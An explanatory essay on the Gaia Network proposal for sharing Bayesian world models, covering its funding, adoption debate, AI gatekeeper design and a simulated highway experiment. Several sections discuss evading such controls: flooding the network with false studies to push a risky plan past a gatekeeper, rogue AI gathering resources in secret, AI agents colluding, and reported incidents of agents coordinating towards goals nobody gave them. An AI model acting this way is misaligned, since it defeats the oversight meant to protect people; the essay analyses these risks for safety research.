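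Self-reported data are also a problem, because a project that hopes to sell credits has a reason to exaggerate. Satellites can check tree cover but not much of what happens in the soil. Digital Gaia did not fully implement the trust models meant to deal with unreliable sources, or the economy based on free energy. Kaufmann said a small, controlled pilot could manage without them. That is fair, but the pilot therefore did not test how the network would handle misleading data from strangers who have something to gain.

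Savimbo also has other ways to support its claims. For a biodiversity project in Villagarzón, in the Putumayo region, it uses its own method based on indicator species, whose presence is a sign of healthy habitat. A general network would have to compete with specialized methods like this, which buyers may find easier to understand.

Fangorn never became a production system, which Leventov and Kaufmann attribute to a lack of funding. Digital Gaia had sought $200,000 through Gitcoin to finish a minimum product within three to six months. The podcast episode *Digital Gaia* also appealed for donations. Aera Force, a decentralized investment group, announced that it had put money into the company but did not give the amount. The users who kept asking for the product had apparently not provided enough money to build it. This doesn't refute Kaufmann's theory of growth, because many young software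 firms need outside money before they have sales.

### Persuading people to join

Agustín Covarrubias raised the problem of adoption on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2024, after spending about two hours on the 2023 post and the primer. He called the project extremely ambitious and said it would surprise him if it spread beyond a few niche users. He argued that it would have to change how scientists plan, fund and publish their work, and persuade businesses and individuals to use a complicated system for their own decisions, all before AI becomes dangerous. He wrote that few scientists know Bayesian methods well and even fewer want to use them, and asked why they would change their habits to join a network that offers little at the beginning.

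Leventov agreed that the overall chances of success were low and the "cold start" problem was huge. But he argued that the early difficulty should not be multiplied by the number of eventual users, because each new member makes the network more attractive to the next. The first users could also benefit from model-based decisions before there was any network to join. On scientists' habits, he pointed out that far fewer of them have heard of infra-Bayesianism, so Covarrubias ought to be even more sceptical of OAA.

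To make the Gaia Network easier to adopt, the consortium planned a tool called ACHIEVER that would build Bayesian approximations of existing simulation programs. The owner of an old physics model written in Fortran could then connect it to the network without rewriting it. The approximation might lose accuracy, but scientists could keep working in the way they know.

Leventov also predicted that something like the Gaia Network would emerge "by default" once enough AI agents used explicit world models to plan, because the benefits of sharing those models would be so large. Covarrubias replied that this argument had many hidden premises, including that firms gain more by sharing their models than by keeping them private, and that models from different firms are similar enough to combine cheaply.

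The exchange changed Covarrubias's mind on some points. He had compared the project to cryptocurrency schemes that promise to remake society, but now called this a weak argument that discredited the network by association. He had also suspected that the project started with a solution and then looked for a problem. Leventov answered that the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on governance, had moved into AI safety in a similar way and with some success, and Covarrubias found this "decently convincing". He was sceptical of OAA too, but said its vagueness made it harder to judge than the Gaia Network. He still doubted that the network was feasible and thought a convincing early product might settle the matter.

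Leventov said that OAA would need AI to automate at least 99 per cent of the technical labour of translating current science into infra-Bayesian form. He wrote that the Gaia Network needs less automation but is still not feasible without massive help from AI tools. Kaufmann had said in the primer that existing technology could provide every capability he described. Both claims can be true, since the software may exist while people remain far too slow to write all the models themselves.

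AI agents can now do much more of that labour than GPT-4 could when it helped with Fangorn. They could probably write and connect many of the network's models. But it is often hard to check whether a model includes the right causes, and better agents do not give a company a reason to share its data.

### After January 2024

In the primer, Kaufmann reported that the Gaia Consortium was growing and working mainly on regional economies and sustainable supply chains. The consortium offered to set up test networks for anyone who wanted to try the system. Kaufmann and Leventov had also promised a complete paper, an engineering roadmap and a research roadmap. In April 2023, Kaufmann and his team had cited a forthcoming paper by Markovic, Champion and Kaufmann on how the network would jointly estimate a model.

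The work that followed was narrower. In February 2024, the physicist Michael Walters joined the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, which connects new researchers with project leaders. His group, led by Kaufmann and Leventov, studied how a shared causal world model could help people measure and improve the safety of AI systems. A year later, Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues published their paper on risk metrics, which tests a gatekeeper in simulation. The paper leaves the network's economy and most of its trust system for later.

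Gaia Lab kept to the wider aim. ErUM-Data-Hub's *GAIA Lab*, an entry from March 2025, expands the name to "General AI Agents" and gives the goal as safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence. By July, in ErUM-Data-Hub's *Gaia Lab*, the group described a network of world models "asymptotically approaching a general intelligence" and said it would establish a protocol for communication between models. This central part of the design was therefore still to come two years after Fangorn. It is unclear whether Digital Gaia itself is still operating in 2026.

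The lab's goal also differs from Davidad's plan, which Leventov and Kaufmann set out to make practical. Davidad wanted to limit the spread of general-purpose AI agents, and in 2023 Leventov and Kaufmann had not decided whether such agents should be allowed on the network at all.

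## Would it make AI safer?

Leventov and Kaufmann think a working network would reduce the danger from AI. It could check AI agents' plans before they act, make a rogue AI easier to notice, make it harder for AI agents to conspire, and help governments and firms agree on what to do. These benefits depend on the network's models being mostly right, so they also argue that the network would converge on the truth even if people tried to corrupt it.

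### A gatekeeper made of many models

A gatekeeper estimates the risk of an AI agent's planned action and blocks or changes the action if the risk is too high. AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has proposed an "AI scientist" for this job. It would be a single system that uses a broad probabilistic model of the world to check every high-stakes action by every AI agent. Kaufmann and Leventov think building one from scratch would be slow and very expensive. In their version, decision engines would check actions by querying models that people had already published for other purposes, and by using the preferences and safety limits that users had shared to get help with their own decisions.

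A good gatekeeper has to allow for the possibility that its best model is wrong. Suppose an AI agent plans to reroute a region's electricity, and the gatekeeper blocks any plan with more than a 1 per cent chance of a serious blackout. The model with the best record, which gets 90 per cent of the weight, estimates the chance at 0.1 per cent. A competing model, with the other 10 per cent of the weight, estimates it at 20 per cent. The weighted average is about 2.1 per cent, so the gatekeeper blocks a plan that the best model alone would have allowed. A network that keeps competing models is well suited to this kind of caution.

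Bengio's project has advanced much further since then. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, he founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montréal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. In July 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) set out a formal safety argument for the system's core, now called Scientist AI. That September, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million in funding from Canada and Germany. The system is still being built. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and their first job would be to check the actions of other AI systems, such as Claude and Gemini. Kaufmann expected a distributed gatekeeper to be cheaper, but so far the funding has gone to the centralized one.

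### Hiding and conspiring

Leventov and Kaufmann argue that a rogue AI would have fewer ways to gather resources in secret if much of the economy ran through the network. For example, a purchase of computer chips might stand out if it did not fit the buyer's published model. They think this would help even if the network never became anything like an AI scientist.

A rogue AI could operate outside the network. If 70 per cent of trade ran through the network, the AI could use the other 30 per cent. The network's privacy rules would also hide a lot of information, since a farm shares its posteriors but keeps its records private. Leventov proposes using zero-knowledge proofs to show that a firm is following a rule, and sees them as the only alternative to surveillance. Even perfect proofs would not cover firms that stayed off the network. Covarrubias was wary of adding blockchain-style tools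 without a clear account of what they would solve.

Collusion is a more awkward problem because AI agents could conspire through the network itself. Leventov and Kaufmann admit in *Gaia Network* that there is a "theoretical possibility" that Gaia agents would collude against humanity and the rest of the living world. They believe the right design could rule this out with very high certainty. They say the network already follows, or could follow, six principles that Eric Drexler proposed for preventing collusion. But they want theorems to support those principles, and they list the mechanisms for preventing collusion as an open research task.

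Within the consortium, Leventov gave another reason to build the network. Without a shared system of constraints and commitments, he expected advanced AIs to create their own, which might have no place for humans. The worry is reasonable, but the contracts, payments and forecasts that help honest agents cooperate would help dishonest ones too. Many Gaia agents might also run on the same few language models. If those models shared a flaw, thousands of agents watching one another would be a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

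In September 2026, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* described recent incidents in which AI agents coordinated towards goals that nobody had given them, such as launching cyberattacks. These incidents did not involve anything like the Gaia Network, but its designers would now have to plan for such behaviour from the start.

Kaufmann also hopes that governments and firms would use shared models to draft and monitor treaties and contracts. Two governments negotiating limits on AI training could test each clause on the same model. He accepts that this would not by itself settle conflicts of power and interest. But each node chooses its own weights, so both governments could get forecasts from the network that favour their own side. Leventov says the network would borrow its governance from other projects, including ways to decide whose preferences count and by how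 much. Those decisions determine what a gatekeeper treats as harm, so people would have to make them before relying on one.

### Would it converge on the truth?

The argument for trusting the network is deliberately circular. If nodes can filter out bad contributions, new evidence will steadily improve the shared models, and people will eventually find and correct any errors that matter. Once the models are mostly right, bad contributions become easier to filter out. Leventov and Kaufmann compare this to the success of open-source software and to an immune system that grows stronger with exposure to disease. They call the argument heuristic and say they have extensive indirect evidence for it but are still seeking direct evidence.

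Two features of the design would help protect against bad evidence. The records are append-only, so an attacker can add false studies but can't delete true ones. Bayesian updating is also reversible, so a node that discovers a bad source can recalculate its beliefs without it. But if a gatekeeper approves a plan based on bad evidence and the plan causes a blackout, correcting the model afterwards won't undo the harm.

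The feedback can also reinforce errors, because a node that judges newcomers by how well they fit the existing models will reject good studies if those models are bad. Leventov and Kaufmann do not say how accurate the network would have to be at the start for the feedback to improve it.

Errors that many models share are the hardest to filter out. Suppose a field holds 50 tonnes of carbon per hectare, but a hundred studies use a satellite method that reads 3 tonnes too high. If each study has a standard deviation of 2 tonnes, pooling them by precision gives about 53 tonnes with a standard deviation of 0.2. The network would assign almost no probability to the true value, and another hundred studies using the same method would reduce the standard deviation further without correcting the error.

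Leventov and Kaufmann recognize part of this problem. They explain in a footnote that if a model gives a possibility zero probability, no evidence can raise it, and that modellers routinely make this mistake by choosing too simple a structure. If the owner of the drooping houseplant considers only dry soil and moist soil, she will never conclude that it has root rot. To fix this, they propose higher-level models that compare other models and take account of context. This works if somebody has published a model that includes the missing cause. In the electricity example, the gatekeeper blocked the plan only because a pessimistic model was available. If modellers all use similar language models to write their code, they may all leave out the same thing.

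Harvests will expose many of the errors that farm models share. But there is no outcome against which to check a model of a disaster that has never happened, and people most need a gatekeeper for these disasters.

An attacker could also flood the network with false studies, because an AI system can write a plausible one in minutes, while a real field trial takes a season. Suppose ten genuine studies put the yield gain from a new maize strain at 10, and an attacker adds ninety that put it at 20. If all of them report the same standard deviation and a node assigns them equal trust, its pooled estimate will be 19. Getting the plan past the electricity gatekeeper might take less effort. If false evidence cut the pessimistic model's weight from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, the estimated risk would fall to 0.5 per cent and the plan would go ahead.

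Leventov and Kaufmann's main defence against bogus sources is trust models, which estimate how likely a source is to be bogus from its identity and past behaviour. These could probably stop a crude flood of false studies from unknown publishers. But Leventov and Kaufmann also claim that filtering would stay economical for "arbitrarily large amounts of contamination", and that a greater variety of errors would make the network more robust. Errors can only do that if somebody identifies them, and checking a false study can take far more work than writing one.

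The consortium has considered asking publishers to put up a stake, which they would presumably lose if their information proved bad. This would make it expensive to flood the network with bad information, but it might also discourage a small farm with honest but unusual results. Digital Gaia ran Fangorn without fully developed trust models, so these defences remain untested.

Double counting can happen without an attacker. Pooling two copies of one study as if they were independent cuts a standard deviation of 2 to $2/\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4, with no new data. Pooling ten copies cuts it to about 0.6. The copies may be hard to recognize, because a national forecast, a review and a neighbour's estimate can all rest on the same field trial.

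The convergence argument makes this mistake easy to make. Leventov and Kaufmann describe agents that take the network's current knowledge as their prior, update it and share their posteriors to form the next version of that knowledge. This is ordinary Bayesian learning if the agents update one at a time, but if a hundred update at once, every posterior contains the same prior, and simple pooling counts that prior a hundred times.

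They have no complete answer to this. It would help if each study published only what its own data add, but the Gaia Protocol does not require this. Leventov and Kaufmann leave open whether passing messages between agents is enough to avoid "trapped priors", beliefs so strong that new evidence barely moves them. Consortium members wrote that sharing between peers was guaranteed to converge on roughly the right beliefs, but they gave no proof. Engineers could probably fix much of the problem by recording which data each posterior is based on.

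### Can the network inherit a guarantee?

Members of the consortium wrote in their discussions that if the convergence argument held, the network would satisfy the conditions for OAA and so inherit its formal guarantees. This is a stronger claim than the one in the published posts. But each proof in davidad's plan covers a particular policy within a particular formal model. Even if the network converged on the truth, somebody would still have to write each proof and recheck it whenever the models changed.

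The role of infra-Bayesianism is also disputed. Kaufmann's "red herring" remark was blunter than his joint post with Leventov. There, they say they are open to davidad's view that infra-Bayesianism could be critical for "compositional reasoning about risk", or working out the risk of a whole system from separate models of its parts.

Suppose a chemical plant has two safety valves, and each fails 1 per cent of the time. Both fail together once in 10,000 times if the failures are independent, but once in 100 times if they always have the same cause. Separate models of the valves can't show which is true. A modeller who wants a single probability has to assume how the failures are related, and independence is the convenient assumption. With infra-Bayesian methods, she could keep the whole range of probabilities and plan for the worst case, in which joint failure is a hundred times more likely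 than under independence.

Kaufmann would have an ordinary Bayesian model include the context, such as a power supply that both valves depend on. That works if the modeller knows about the power supply, or at least allows for some hidden connection. On a network of models built by strangers, she may have little idea how the models are connected, which makes davidad's concern more serious. Planning for the worst case also has a drawback, because a gatekeeper will block almost everything if the range is too wide.

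Starting with approximate Bayesian models is sensible for crop advice, but it leaves open whether those models can support any guarantee while they remain approximate.

Bengio and colleagues show that they can, under strict conditions. Their predictor learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior, and they group possible predictors by how far each one is from that target. They argue that dangerous predictors are rare in every group, because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They also argue that training would not favour the dangerous ones, because it never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. The result is

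$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \leq C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

where $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ limits how much training can multiply that share. If the share were one in a million and training could multiply it by at most 100, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be no more than one in 10,000. These numbers are only illustrative. The team argues that the real values are small but has yet to measure them.

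Little of this would apply to the Gaia Network. The result covers a single predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave interactions between several predictors to future work. The result also requires that nobody has selected the data to mislead, but the Gaia Network would accept data from people with strong reasons to mislead.

The rule against rewarding agents for the effects of their answers is a subtler obstacle. A Gaia agent could learn from a harvest without breaking this rule, as long as it treated the harvest as another observation. But the network's market would pay sources for improving buyers' chances of reaching their goals, and agents that earned more would presumably spread. This would select agents by the effects of their answers, which Bengio and colleagues consider a route to hidden goals.

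Even for a single predictor, the bound is relative to the posterior rather than the truth. If the data contain no evidence of a danger, an honest predictor will miss it, and the theorem does not cover such mistakes. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) accordingly describes the case as resting on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee.

Scientist AI's training data distinguish "someone claimed that X is true" from "X is true", a distinction that would be worth borrowing for Gaia. If Gaia agents treated a stranger's posterior as a claim to explain, they could consider whether the stranger was lying or repeating somebody else's result.

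*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that any algorithm that labels every AI agent safe or unsafe will mislabel at least one. The proof uses an agent that runs the algorithm on itself and then does the opposite, acting dangerously if labelled safe and harmlessly if labelled unsafe. A gatekeeper therefore cannot be right about everything. It can still be useful if it blocks whatever it cannot verify, but it will then block some harmless actions too.

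### Gatekeepers on a simulated highway

Walters and colleagues tested a gatekeeper on a simulated highway with 24 self-driving cars. Twelve were background traffic, set to change lanes more aggressively. The other twelve could drive in a "Defensive" style or a "Hotshot" style, which tolerates tailgating and risky lane changes. Cars with gatekeepers started as Hotshots, and a gatekeeper that predicted trouble switched its car to Defensive. In runs where only some of the twelve had gatekeepers, the others stayed Hotshots throughout.

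Every five steps, each gatekeeper simulated 128 possible futures, looking ten steps ahead, and calculated the risk as

$$\text{risk} = \sum_{k \leq 10} \gamma^{k}\,\bar{L}_{k}$$

where $\bar{L}_{k}$ is the average loss $k$ steps ahead across the simulated futures, and $\gamma$ is a discount that gives later steps less weight. The loss was higher if a car crashed, strayed from its target speed or closed in on its neighbours too fast. Each gatekeeper then replaced its own figure with the average for its neighbourhood. It switched the car to Defensive when this average rose above 2.2, and back to Hotshot when it fell below 1.8.

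A car that averages its own risk with its neighbours' responds to danger around it, but it can overlook danger to itself. If one car's risk is 5 and four neighbours each have a risk of 1, the average is 1.8, so a Hotshot would carry on as before.

The team ran each configuration 1,200 times, for up to 80 steps:

| Cars with gatekeepers | Result |
|---|---|
| None, all Hotshot | Best speed score, but many more crashes than all-Defensive |
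| None, all Defensive | Far fewer crashes, with a lower speed score |
| 4 of 12 | Slightly fewer crashes than all-Hotshot |
| 12 of 12 | Crashes close to all-Defensive for the first half, then diverging; speed score close to all-Hotshot in the first half |

With gatekeepers in all twelve cars, the average loss around step 25 was well below that of either fixed driving style, even though for most of the run only about 10 to 40 per cent of the cars were driving defensively.

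The result for four cars is weaker than the abstract suggests. Walters and colleagues say in the abstract that even a few gatekeepers can bring significant safety benefits to the whole system, but in the results they describe crashes as only "slightly but measurably better". They also ended a run when one of four tracked cars with gatekeepers crashed, so it is hard to tell how much the other drivers benefited.

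The experiment supports the gatekeeper's rule under very favourable conditions. The gatekeepers had full information about the simulated world, and the team assumed that its loss function correctly described what people want. The team therefore dropped the parts of the free energy formula that deal with uncertainty, leaving an ordinary discounted expected loss. The experiment did not test the Gaia Network itself, because the cars did not publish models, pool strangers' posteriors, buy information or have to detect lies. A more revealing experiment would give the gatekeepers a mistaken model of the other drivers and see whether pooling corrected the mistake or made them more confident in it.

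### Why would AI companies use it?

The network might also speed up the development of the systems it would have to control. Leventov and Kaufmann acknowledge that open competition between Gaia agents would increase the pressure to turn them into general AI, which could be "an extra risk of Gaia relative to OAA". An agent that could work in many fields would probably earn more than one limited to maize, and might also be better at defeating the safeguards against collusion.

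*Gaia Network: A Step-by-Step Route to the Open Agency Architecture* says an early version of the network would not need a decision on whether to admit general AI. But the consortium's longer-term plans would make a ban difficult, because its members expect people to build general-purpose agents automatically from the network's models. The network would also need a way to detect general agents posing as narrow ones.

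Covarrubias asked why companies developing general AI would want to work this way. Leventov replied that he didn't know, but that they might become convinced it was safe, or a broad consensus might coerce them, possibly through economic pressure. He called this a collective action problem and said people could ask the same question of any AI safety plan.

That is fair, and LawZero cannot make a company install its guardrail either. But Kaufmann's case depends on ordinary incentives producing safety as a by-product. Those incentives might produce useful models without giving an AI company any reason to submit its agents' plans to a gatekeeper that could delay or block them. Doing so could also lose the company business to competitors that skipped this check.

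Customers could provide some of the pressure to use a gatekeeper. A food company that used an AI agent to manage its supplies might insist on one, because it would bear much of the cost of a mistake. Be Giant similarly describes LawZero's aim as giving control to the people who use and deploy AI instead of the few companies that build it. But when an AI company runs its most advanced models internally, there is no customer to insist on a gatekeeper, so a government would probably have to require one.
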